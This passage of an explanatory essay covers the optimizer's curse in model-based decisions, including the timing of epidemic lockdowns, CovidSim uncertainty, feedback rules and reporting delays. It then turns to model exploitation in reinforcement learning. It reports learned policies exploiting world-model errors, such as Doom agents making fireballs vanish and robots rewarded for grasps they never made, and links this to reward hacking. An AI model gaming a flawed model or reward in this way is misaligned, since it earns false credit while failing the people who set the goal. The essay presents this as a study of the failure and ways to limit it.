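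Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested the correction at Meta, which runs thousands of randomized experiments on its products. In simulations with the right prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias. It did worse when the prior mean was wrong, and it could do worse than no correction when a few true effects were much larger than a bell curve would predict. The team also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12% less error, and a version that shrinks very large estimates less predicted them with 21% less error.

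Those gains are encouraging, but Meta had many past experiments from which to estimate its prior, and randomization made the standard errors fairly trustworthy. A government planning a lockdown has few comparable cases. Shrinking the largest estimates less is also riskier for lockdown decisions, because an implausibly large benefit may come from a fault in the epidemic model.

Mudd and colleagues point out that the Bayesian argument also fails when a team tests one product change repeatedly and analyses only the successful tests. In that case, shrinkage alone is not enough. Planners would make the same mistake if they ran one measure through many versions of a model and kept only the most favourable result.

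### When no version of the model is right

The proof at the start of this section assumed unbiased estimates, which a misspecified model does not provide even with unlimited data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead to a decision with no benefit. In one version of its example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through zero to data from randomly chosen doses. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefits, but it keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is zero.

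More data would give the same line. A Bayesian who considered only straight lines would become increasingly certain of it, so σ would shrink towards zero and the correction would disappear. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that real problems have many more variables, and so many more rare combinations where a model can be wrong without losing much accuracy overall.

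A simple bound explains why average accuracy offers so little protection. Let ε be the largest error in the model's estimate for any option, and let δ be how far the search falls short of the best score available in the model. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) shows that the chosen option is worse than the best one by at most

2ε + δ

The model may underrate the best option by up to ε, its largest error, and overrate the chosen one by up to the same amount. The search may also miss the model's highest-rated option by up to δ. A better search algorithm reduces only δ. In the dose example, δ is zero and the average error is small, but ε is 99.5. Searching over more options can increase ε, because adding options never lowers the largest error and may raise it.

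Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations to get more of them into work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. A method from an earlier published study, trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, still estimated that its optimized assignments would raise employment by around 60%. Published studies of real refugee programmes had used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can estimate gains of that size when there are none, although it does not show that the real programmes fail.

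Researchers often evaluate a policy with the same model used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a model, and 35 used exactly the same model to optimize the decision and to measure the improvement. The models included SIR epidemic models. Re-estimating the model on a separate sample is safer, but it does not help when both versions make the same mistake, as they would with the straight line.

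Another method uses only past cases in which people happened to receive what the new policy would have given them, and weights those cases by how likely that was. With random assignment, this gives an unbiased estimate without a model of the outcomes. In the refugee simulation, however, the estimates varied too much to be useful, because few refugees had gone to the location that the policy would have chosen. A planner comparing 1,000 national lockdown schedules would have even fewer cases to use, since hardly any country will have followed the schedule that comes out best.

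## How an optimized lockdown fails when its timing is slightly wrong

An official who uses an epidemic model to choose the best lockdown date relies on its predictions several weeks ahead, and small errors compound over that time. In the SIR example (R0 = 3 and a 14-day infectious period), infections initially grow 2.7-fold a week, or 55-fold in 28 days. If R0 is actually 3.5, the 28-day forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7. In general, if a model's daily growth rate is too low by δ, its forecast is too low by a factor of exp(δh) after h days.

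Miscounting infections does similar damage. An official who believes 1% of the population is infectious, when the true figure is 2.7%, is a week behind the epidemic. Missing half of all infections puts the official about five days behind.

### The best possible lockdown

Morris and colleagues looked for the 28-day intervention that would produce the lowest possible peak. In their model, officials could set transmission anywhere between zero and its normal level, and change it at any moment. They proved that a single best solution exists, and that it has two phases. Officials first hold infections level by allowing just enough contact for each infectious person to infect one other. They then stop transmission completely until the 28 days run out.

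With R0 = 3, the optimal lockdown starts when 13.8% of the population is infectious. It holds infections at that level for about 17 days, then stops transmission completely for the last 11. After it ends, infections grow again in a planned second wave, which peaks at the same 13.8%, compared with 30% if nobody intervenes. If no second wave occurs, the lockdown started too late, because an earlier one of the same length would have given a lower peak.

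No government could adjust people's contacts so finely. Morris and colleagues found that a lockdown of constant strictness does almost as well if officials choose its strictness and start date correctly. A complete stop to transmission for all 28 days limits the peak to 16% and is the simplest example of why timing matters so much.

Dividing the SIR equation for dI/dt by the one for dS/dt gives

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 × S)

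It follows that I + S − ln(S)/R0 stays constant while nobody intervenes. Infections always peak when S = 1/R0, so anything that lowers this quantity lowers the next peak by the same amount. During a complete lockdown, S does not change, and 86.5% of the infectious people recover (1 − e⁻², because 28 days is two infectious periods). If a share I₀ of the population is infectious when the lockdown starts, then

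later peak = 30% − 0.865 × I₀

The starting level I₀ is a peak, because infections fall as soon as the lockdown begins. Delaying the lockdown raises this first peak and lowers the second, so the best start date makes the two equal, at 16%.

| Start of the 28-day lockdown | Infectious at the start | Later peak | Highest level | Highest level with a sustained 25% cut in transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
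| Two weeks early | 3% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| One week early | 8% | 23% | 23% | 14% |
| Best date | 16% | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| One week late | 26% | 8% | 26% | 15% |
| Two weeks late | 30% | 4% | 30% | 18% |
| No lockdown | | | 30% | 20% |

Starting a week late loses about two-thirds of the benefit of a complete lockdown and about 60% of the benefit of the two-phase solution. After a two-week delay, almost no benefit is left. Morris and colleagues write that starting a week late barely reduces the peak compared with doing nothing, which is slightly too strong for these parameters.

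### Why the best date is so unforgiving

The official is trying to minimize the higher of two peaks. Each day of waiting raises one peak and lowers the other, so the best date is when the two are equal. This is a sharp minimum, and even a small error in either direction makes the higher peak noticeably worse. At many other optima, the outcome is nearly flat around the best choice, so a small error changes it very little.

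The corner also lies where the epidemic curve is near its steepest. A lockdown lowers the later peak by letting infectious people recover without infecting others, so it achieves little until many people are infectious. By then, infections are growing by 1.4 percentage points a day. Starting a day late adds all of that growth to the first peak, while starting a day early adds 86.5% of it, about 1.2 points, to the later peak. Each additional day early adds less to the later peak, because infections grow more slowly earlier in the epidemic.

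Acting early also gives officials time to respond, because the higher peak comes after the lockdown. If they act late, the worst has already happened by the time the lockdown takes effect.

The more finely optimized two-phase solution lowers the peak by only 2.3 percentage points more than a complete lockdown does, and carrying it out two days late would cancel that gain.

An official can follow the plan to the day and still make a timing error of this size, because early case counts fit both R0 = 3 with a two-week infectious period and R0 = 2 with a one-week period. The best date for a complete lockdown is about six days earlier if R0 is 2. Planning for R0 = 3 when R0 is really 2 gives a peak of 12% when 8% was possible, and the reverse mistake gives 22% when 16% was possible.

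Morris and colleagues recommend combining a lockdown with a mild measure that lasts for the whole epidemic. The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting transmission by 25% throughout, with the lockdown timed to suit the slower epidemic. A one-week error then adds three or four percentage points to the peak instead of seven to nine, because infections change less in a week. Even without a lockdown, the mild measure keeps the peak just under 20%, which is lower than the peak with a 28-day lockdown that starts a week early or late.

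This comparison favours the mild measure because the optimization problem penalizes only days of lockdown. A 25% cut in contacts for the length of an epidemic could harm a society more than four weeks of lockdown would.

### What the SIR result leaves out

Measuring a lockdown's burden only by its duration also makes a complete stop to transmission count as no more burdensome than a slight reduction of the same length. A more realistic measure would probably change both the best strictness and the best date.

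The model also assumes that people behave normally until the lockdown begins, even when a quarter of the population is infectious. In reality, many would stay at home. Infections would then grow more slowly near the peak, so starting the lockdown late would do less harm, and a well-timed lockdown would achieve less. The SIR result is therefore better evidence that timing matters than of how much difference a week's delay would make.

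Whether to act early depends on the aim. Lowering the peak protects hospitals, but a government may care more about total infections. For a disease with R0 = 3 and a five-day infectious period, a 20-day lockdown that cuts transmission by 75% results in the fewest infections if it starts well into the epidemic, and starting too early is about as bad as starting too late. Adding a week of restrictions before that lockdown, with the same end date, leads to almost 20% more infections in the long run, because more people are still susceptible when the lockdown ends and a second wave begins.

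Neither calculation includes a vaccine. If one is a few months away, postponing infections may prevent them. The equations also never let infections reach zero, so they can't represent the strategy of Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand, which stopped local transmission and then guarded against new cases from abroad.

Morris and colleagues unrealistically assumed that officials get only the date wrong and know R0, the recovery rate and the current number of infections exactly. Real officials are wrong about all four at once.

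### Does a more detailed model help?

CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that helped turn British policy towards suppression in March 2020, represents individual people in households, schools and workplaces. It has 940 input parameters, many of which have no effect on a COVID-19 simulation. With advice from its developers, researchers tested 60 of them and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a plausible range, treated all values in it as equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two policies.

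Both policies closed schools and universities and imposed social distancing when weekly intensive care admissions passed an upper limit, then lifted those measures when admissions fell below a lower one. Households with a suspected case also isolated. To compare the uncertainty in the model's inputs with the uncertainty in its outputs, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its average.

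| | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start and end restrictions | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average relative uncertainty of the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average relative uncertainty of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

Imperial's March 2020 report gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the strict policy. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high, and totals five or six times as high had a small probability in the model. Under the looser policy, a run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached that total in under 200. A planner who saw only the standard run would have expected much more time to prepare.

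Three inputs accounted for half of the variance in deaths under the strict policy and two-thirds under the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The last two describe how well interventions work, which a planner most needs to know when choosing between them.

Actual UK deaths rose well above even this wider range of predictions for the strict policy, and the predictions for the looser policy fitted only somewhat better. In both cases the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than the model assumed. Varying 19 inputs could not correct this because R0, the starting conditions and the model's structure stayed fixed.

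The amplification figures depend on ranges that experts chose partly by judgement, so another team might have obtained different figures. The figures do not undermine the main conclusions of the March 2020 report, that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The report was not presented as a forecast of deaths over the following months. However, the tests are a reason not to use a single run of CovidSim to choose exact trigger levels or dates.

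### Rules that respond to new data

Officials can adjust measures as the epidemic develops instead of setting every date in advance. Engineers call this feedback. A thermostat, for example, turns up the heating whenever the temperature falls, so it can keep a room warm without a weather forecast.

One model of an epidemic and an economy allows a direct comparison. A planner reduces employment to slow transmission until a vaccine arrives, and tries to minimize the combined loss from deaths and lost production. People also work less of their own accord as deaths rise. The planner can use one of three approaches:

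- A fixed plan keeps employment at the same reduced level throughout.
- An optimal plan, computed once at the start, changes the level over time. It does better than the fixed plan if the parameters are right, and a simplified version with only three levels over 18 months does almost as well.
- A feedback rule tracks the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person is currently infecting. It tightens restrictions when the number is above a target just below 1 and relaxes them when it is below.

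When the planner's estimate of R0 was wrong, the optimal plan changed restrictions at the wrong times, causing many more deaths if the virus was more contagious than expected and needless economic losses if it was less contagious. The feedback rule performed nearly as well as the optimal plan when the estimate was right and far better when it was wrong.

The target explains much of this difference. As R0 varied from about 2.6 to 3.2, the best reduction in employment during the strictest phase varied by around 400%, but the resulting effective reproduction number varied by only about 6%. A planner can therefore be badly wrong about how strict to be and still choose a good target. However, feedback does not correct a bad target. If the vaccine never arrived, the rule would keep steering towards a target chosen on the assumption that it would arrive.

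Officials following a plan can also respond to the wrong data. *Control of SIR Epidemics* (She, Xin and colleagues, 2024) studies officials who test people and isolate those infected, aiming to keep infections at or below 1% of the population with as little isolation as possible. With perfect information, they should do nothing until infections reach 1%, then hold them there until enough of the population is immune. To do this, they should set the isolation rate at each moment to βS − γ, which exactly cancels the growth in infections.

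This leaves no margin for error. In an example with β = 0.16 and γ = 1/30 per day, officials know S exactly but estimate β 5% too low and γ 5% too high. Infections then keep growing by about 1% a day after reaching the limit, and about nine months later they reach 6% of the population, six times the limit. The formula adjusts for the falling number of susceptible people but not for infections being above the 1% limit.

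She and her colleagues propose using the most pessimistic values that the data allow. They prove that infections stay within the limit if the true values lie inside the estimated ranges. The extra burden shrinks as the estimates improve, but it can be large. If officials make the same 5% errors in the cautious direction, infections in the example fade away after about 18% of the population has caught the disease. Officials would still keep testing at a high rate, because the rule requires it until the population reaches a level of immunity that it never attains.

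A rule that responds to infections avoids both problems. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) presents one that sets restrictions according to the gap between hospital cases and a target, both now and over time. The rule uses the logarithm of hospital cases. If hospitals see a constant share of infections, this logarithm differs from the logarithm of infections by a constant amount, so officials can follow growth without knowing the share.

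In 400 simulated epidemics, R0 ranged from 1.04 to 5.18 and the delay between infection and hospital admission averaged 14 days. Under a fixed plan that relaxed restrictions at the start of May, 40% of the simulations exceeded 13,500 infections after the end of June. With the feedback rule, which updated restrictions every two weeks, infections stayed below 550 in every simulation, but it was less certain how strict the restrictions would be.

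That comparison overstates the practical advantage of feedback, since no government would let infections rise sharply for two months without reacting. A more useful test compared two feedback rules after compliance fell on day 50. The rule that used past gaps between infections and the target brought infections back to the target, while the one that used only the latest count let them settle at a higher level. Officials who tighten restrictions in response to current cases are already using feedback, but may be using it badly. Every version also assumes that the strictest measures are enough to stop the virus from spreading.

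### How reporting delays limit feedback

Adjusting restrictions to the latest data means responding to the epidemic as it was when the people in those data caught the virus. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, point to the virus's short doubling time and the long delay before interventions take effect. When infections grow 2.7-fold a week and take two weeks to appear in the data, there are already more than seven times as many as the data show.

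van Heusden and colleagues measured what faster information would be worth. Replacing hospital data that were 14 days old with public test results that were two days old reduced cumulative infections in a simulated outbreak by 80%. It also required 6.7% less restriction overall, because officials could act sooner. Slow decisions caused similar trouble. Daily, weekly and fortnightly updates all worked about equally well, but updates every four weeks made infections swing up and down.

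If the delay is long enough, ignoring the data can be better than responding to it. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) tested an algorithm that makes a new decision every week. It estimates transmission from reported cases, simulates the next 12 days under no measures, social distancing and full lockdown, and chooses the option with the best expected balance between limiting the burden of restrictions and meeting a target of 5,000 infections a day. Planning algorithms that use learned models often replan in the same way.

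The algorithm usually controlled infections at a lower cost than either a rule that imposes and lifts lockdowns when cases cross set thresholds or a timetable that repeats 45 days of lockdown and 9 days without restrictions regardless of the data. But once the average reporting delay reached about 10.5 to 14 days, a timetable could do better.

The growth in infections during a reporting delay predicts how much harm the delay does. With Beregi and Parag's values, uncontrolled COVID-19 infections grow about 150-fold in 21 days, while Ebola, which spreads more slowly, grows about fourfold. In the simulations with a nearly constant 21-day delay, COVID-19 infections under the algorithm's control peaked at 100 to 1,000 times the target, but Ebola infections peaked at only four to five times. Delays that varied from case to case did less harm than constant ones with the same average, because some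 reports still arrived quickly.

Bad data doesn't affect the timetable, but the timetable still depends on the model being right. Beregi and Parag chose its periods of 45 and 9 days so that infections would neither grow nor shrink much over a full cycle, which requires knowing R0 and the effect of a lockdown. If the virus were more contagious than the planner believed, each cycle would end with more infections than the one before, and the timetable would stay the same.

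Underreporting was less of a problem than delayed reporting. When only 30% of infections appeared in the data, but without delay, the algorithm still kept reported cases near the target. True infections were higher, with larger peaks, but stayed under control. For a government that sets restrictions based on case data, a fast count of some infections may therefore be more useful than a complete count that arrives two weeks later.

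## How planning inside a learned model magnifies its errors

The planners in the lockdown examples used epidemiologists' equations. A planner can also learn its transition model, usually a neural network, from records of past states, actions and outcomes. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a program improves a policy by trying actions and keeping the changes that earn more reward. The learned model, called a world model, lets the program train on simulated futures, which is useful when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. But a policy can score well in the model because the model is wrong, and then do worse in reality, a failure called model exploitation.

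### How a policy drifts away from the data

Training usually follows these steps:

1. A program records what happens under an existing policy: each state, the action taken and the next state.
2. It fits a transition model to those records.
3. It runs the current policy inside the model, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. A simulated sequence of this kind is a rollout.
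4. It changes the policy so that rollouts earn more reward, then returns to step 3, often many times before anyone tries the policy in reality.

At first the model's predictions are fairly good, because the policy still behaves much like the one that produced the records. Each change to the policy can then take it further into states that the records hardly cover.

Suppose a country's records come only from weeks when hospitals had free beds, and 1% of infected people died. A model fitted to these records will probably predict that 1% also die when hospitals are full, though the true figure might be 3%. In the model, letting infections surge avoids the harm of restrictions without making the disease deadlier, so training moves the policy towards a surge. If the model had instead predicted that 10% would die, training would have moved the policy away from surges, and the planner might never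 have discovered the error.

Training a policy inside a learned model favors policies that exploit the model's overestimates of reward. This is the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies, and planning over many steps makes it worse. The policy influences which states come next, so it can stay where the model is wrong and collect false reward at every step.

Modellers usually test a model's predictions on records they held back from training, but this does not prevent the problem, because those records also come from weeks with free beds. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that such tests can only establish accuracy for states like those in the data, while training steers the policy towards states unlike them.

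### From a video game to robots

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They fitted a transition model to 10,000 games of random play and trained the policy entirely inside it. In some rollouts, the policy moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed, neither of which works in the real game.

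Adding randomness to the model's predictions made such tricks harder to find. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness there is, and a game lasts at most 2,100 steps:

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 steps | 193 steps |
| 0.50 | 2,060 steps | 196 steps |
| 1.00 | 1,145 steps | 868 steps |
| 1.15 | 918 steps | 1,092 steps |
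| 1.30 | 732 steps | 753 steps |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was almost perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survived for 210 steps. Exploitation doesn't fully explain this result, because with so little randomness the simulated monsters failed to fire no matter what the player did. Almost any policy would have looked perfect, so the program had nothing to learn from.

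Kurutach and colleagues found a clearer case in a simulated swimming robot. When they used a single learned model, each round of training raised the policy's predicted performance while its real performance fell. Training on 5 to 20 models, with one picked at random for each step, made learning more stable because the policy could not rely on the errors of any one model. But all the models learned from the same data, so they could still share an error, as COVID-19 forecast models often did.

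The problem persists in current systems. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that generate video for training robots. Most of the demonstrations these models learn from show a robot succeeding, so the models can wrongly predict success when a policy makes a mistake. In a generated video, an object may snap into the gripper before the gripper has touched it, and the policy earns a reward for a grasp it didn't make.

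Liu and colleagues added recordings of failed attempts and trained the model to match real outcomes over several consecutive stretches of video. The chance that it would rank a failed sequence of actions above a successful one fell from 29% to 15%. Training policies in the improved model raised their success rate on four real-robot tasks by 20 percentage points. Training in the uncorrected model raised it by 8 points, so a model with these faults can still be worth using.

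### The simulation lemma

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's predicted value when the transition model is slightly wrong at each step.

Suppose the model has the right rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action (the total variation distance). If δ is 0.01, a simulated future and a real one can follow the same path with a probability of at least 99% at each step. The chance that they have parted after t steps is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is never more than tδ. The expected reward at step t is therefore wrong by at most tδ. Adding up these errors with discount factor γ gives

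error in value ≤ Σ γᵗ tδ = δγ/(1 − γ)² = δH(H − 1)

where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The limit grows with roughly the square of H because a longer horizon adds more steps, and the later steps can be more wrong than the earlier ones.

Suppose a hospital earns a reward of 1 for each day it stays open and has a 1% chance each day of closing for good. The model leaves out this risk.

| Effective horizon (days) | Value in the model | True value | Error | Limit from the original lemma |
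|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 200 | 200 | 66.9 | 133.1 | 398 |

Planning ten times as far ahead, 100 days instead of 10, makes the error 60 times as large. At 200 days, the original limit is higher than the total reward available, so it says nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the way the lemma adds another δ at every step, even after the simulated and real futures have almost certainly parted. They kept track of the probability that the two still agree, which gives

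error in value ≤ H − H/(1 + δ(H − 1))

The hospital example reaches this limit exactly, so the limit cannot be tightened. The error can grow with the square of the horizon while δH is small, but it levels off once the model is nearly as inaccurate as it can be.

Lobel and Parr also show that, as with single decisions, the model's best policy is worse in reality than the truly best policy by at most twice the error in value.

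### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

An error in value does no harm if every policy keeps its place in the ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by ranking. Write J(π) for the value of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

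This is broader than the usual meaning, because the two policies need only exist. No optimizer has to have chosen either of them.

The paper's main theorem is that any two models rank at least two policies in opposite orders, unless one of the models is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, as the Doom model nearly did at its lowest temperature. Two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem holds for any set of policies that includes policies that choose actions at random, along with all small adjustments to their probabilities.

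The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its performance in the two models. In each model, some direction of change improves the policy fastest. If these directions differ for any policy, some small change to that policy improves it in one model and worsens it in the other, so the original and changed policies rank in opposite orders in the two models. If the directions agree for every policy, the models are equivalent.

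The theorem is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Two models that are not equivalent must, by definition, rank some policies differently, but the difference could be only that one model rates two policies as equal and the other ranks one higher. The theorem shows that in a large policy set, the models always rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

The result does not cover an official who compares 1,000 fixed lockdown schedules, because that is a finite set. For finite sets, the paper found no simple condition that guarantees a safe but imperfect model. Its counterexample has three policies that rank in the same order under every possible transition model, so nothing in it can be exploited. The results also assume a finite number of states, all visible to the planner, whereas officials see only part of an epidemic.

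### The link to reward hacking

The definition comes from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues (2022) on reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. In model exploitation, the reward is correct and the error is in the transition model instead.

A policy's value is the total reward across all state-action pairs, with each reward weighted by how often the policy leads to that pair and later visits counting for less. An error in either the rewards or the frequencies can reverse the ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model misranks two policies, some wrong reward function would misrank them too. The paper's theorem about large policy sets covers both kinds of error and includes the earlier result on reward hacking as a special case.

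A bad decision does not always come from errors in the epidemic model. An official who compares two fixed lockdown schedules only by the cost of restrictions will get the same ranking from every epidemic model, because that cost does not depend on the epidemic. The official may still choose badly because this comparison ignores deaths, but a better epidemic model would not change the choice.

### The safe horizon

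Small reversals may not matter to a planner. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. For that to happen, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must be larger than ε. If Lobel and Parr's limit on the error is no more than ε, a reversal of this size is impossible. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives

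H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most H, the safe horizon. With a tolerance of ε = 1, the most reward that a single step can earn, the square root simplifies to 2/√δ and the formula becomes H = 1 + 1/√δ:

| Model error δ | Safe effective horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.05 | 5.5 steps |
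| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps |

Doubling the safe horizon requires cutting the model's error to roughly a quarter. If each step is a day, even a model that is never more than 1% wrong is guaranteed safe for only 11 days, less than half of the 28-day lockdown in the earlier example.

### How much the result says about real planners

A reversal among the policies does not necessarily affect which one the optimizer chooses. If the two models disagree only about which of two terrible policies is worse, a planner will still choose the best one. The paper extends its theorem to sets that contain only nearly optimal policies, but if those policies are all nearly the best in reality, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Serious harm requires a policy that ranks first in the model but far down in reality, and the theorem does not prove that such a policy exists.

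The paper's examples, with three states and an effective horizon of 10, show how cautious the formula can be. For one pair of models with δ = 0.81, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. Another pair had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a much larger reversal of 4.35, so δ was a poor guide to which pair was more dangerous.

One reason is that δ comes from the single worst state and action. A model that is wrong only in one state, which no sensible policy visits, can have the same δ as a model that is wrong everywhere. A planner will also struggle to measure δ, because the worst errors are likely to be in states with no data.

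Epidemic models expose a more basic weakness. Two SIR models of a city of a million people might differ only in R0, with 3 in the first and 3.01 in the second. If 10,000 people are infectious today and everyone else is susceptible, the first model predicts 11,407 infectious people tomorrow and the second predicts 11,414. Both models are deterministic, so each puts all of its probability on its own number. Their predictions therefore don't overlap, and δ is 1, the highest possible value. A model with R0 = 30 would also have a δ of 1. The safe horizon is two steps in every case, even though the first two models still differ by only about 2% after four weeks of early growth.

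Adding chance to the models does not solve this. If the number of new infections varies randomly (as a Poisson count), δ for the city's situation falls to about 0.06. In a country of 60 million with the same shares of the population and the same error in R0, δ is about 0.45, because random variation is relatively smaller in a large population.

For epidemics, a planner needs a measure of how far apart two predictions are. One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. Liu and colleagues used a version of it to correct their robot models. But a small distance after one day would not guarantee a small one after a month, because differences between epidemics can grow exponentially.

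### Short horizons and replanning

Planners can limit the damage by using the model for only a few steps at a time. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) replaced a few long rollouts with many short ones, each starting from a state in the real data. Errors then have less time to build up, and the policy is less likely to stray far from that data.

On a task with a simulated one-legged robot, rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for learning. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough but worked less well than shorter ones, and single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. The best schedule began with one step and increased to 15. The trained policy's predicted and real rewards were highly correlated, so Janner and colleagues found little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors. On their other tasks, the models tended to underestimate the real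 rewards.

Their experiments also show why worst-case limits should not be taken literally. They had derived one limit that grows with the square of the effective horizon, as the simulation lemma does, and another for short rollouts. Taken at face value, the second implied that the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. The method worked because the learned models were much more accurate under new policies than the theory assumed.

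A planner can also make a new plan after every step. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) presents one such method. In one version, a policy proposes five sequences of actions, the model predicts the results 15 steps ahead, and the planner adjusts each sequence to increase its predicted reward. The planner then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state and starts again.

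Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which the planner must swing a two-part pendulum upright. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning may explain this. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three training runs on one task, with ten test episodes per run. The planner also scored an average of only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the test shows that the predictions were realistic about a mediocre policy. On a harder task, controlling a simulated dog, a related planner's estimates of future reward were too high early in training and too low by the end.

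A planner that predicts 15 steps ahead can have a much longer effective horizon. Dream-MPC adds an estimate of all the reward after the last predicted step, and this version uses a discount factor of 0.99, so its effective horizon is about 100 steps. The safe-horizon formula applies to this longer horizon. A planner could meet the formula's condition by giving later rewards less weight, but an official who did that would give too little weight to next month's deaths.

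The estimate of reward after a rollout ends can itself be too high, which is an argument for longer rollouts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate's weight is 95% after a rollout of 5 steps but 13% after one of 200. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained policies from fixed datasets without the usual penalties for uncertainty. Their method routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, while versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated future reward. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

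This conflicts less with the case for short rollouts than it seems to. Ni and colleagues trained several models and ended a rollout when the models disagreed too much, so rollouts were long only where the models agreed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) also adapts rollout length to where the model is reliable. The cut-off is hard to choose because a strict one discards useful simulated experience and a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict, as the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out.

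Replanning has two further limits for an epidemic planner. It corrects the planner's view of the current state, but not errors in the model's estimate of what a measure does. If the model overestimates the effect of a lockdown, every new plan will repeat the mistake until someone refits the model. Replanning also depends on fresh observations. A robot gets them many times a second, while case reports can reach officials two weeks late.

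### Repairing the model with human judgement

The most direct remedy is to collect more data where the model is wrong, but this can be dangerous. No government would fill its hospitals just to improve its forecasts. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to compare simulated futures instead. The model generates two short sequences, a person says which is more realistic, and the program adjusts the model to make that sequence more probable. If ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to sequences A and B, the method assumes that

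probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

People comparing simulated sequences have to judge which is more realistic, not which does better at the task. In a simulated maze, a policy may reach the goal quickly by passing through a wall. People would reject that sequence as unrealistic, but if they were asked to judge success, they might choose it and reinforce the error.

RENEW concentrates its questions on states where several versions of the model disagree. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly in two sizes of maze, before and after training on 1,600 comparisons:

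| | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Questions spread evenly | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Questions aimed at uncertain states (RENEW) | 97.2% | 94.9% |

The test environments were small, and a program that knew the true transitions answered the questions, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people, who make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the models but did not test whether policies trained in them did better. Comparisons also carry little information. A model learned from scratch needed about a million of them to match one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions.

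The method relies on errors being easy for people to recognize. Anyone can see that a robot should not pass through a wall, but the early case curves of epidemics with R0 = 2 and R0 = 3 can look almost identical, even to an epidemiologist. People might notice if infections vanished overnight in a simulated epidemic, but they would be much less likely to notice the errors that affect when a lockdown should start.

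## Policies learned in epidemic simulators and how they were tested

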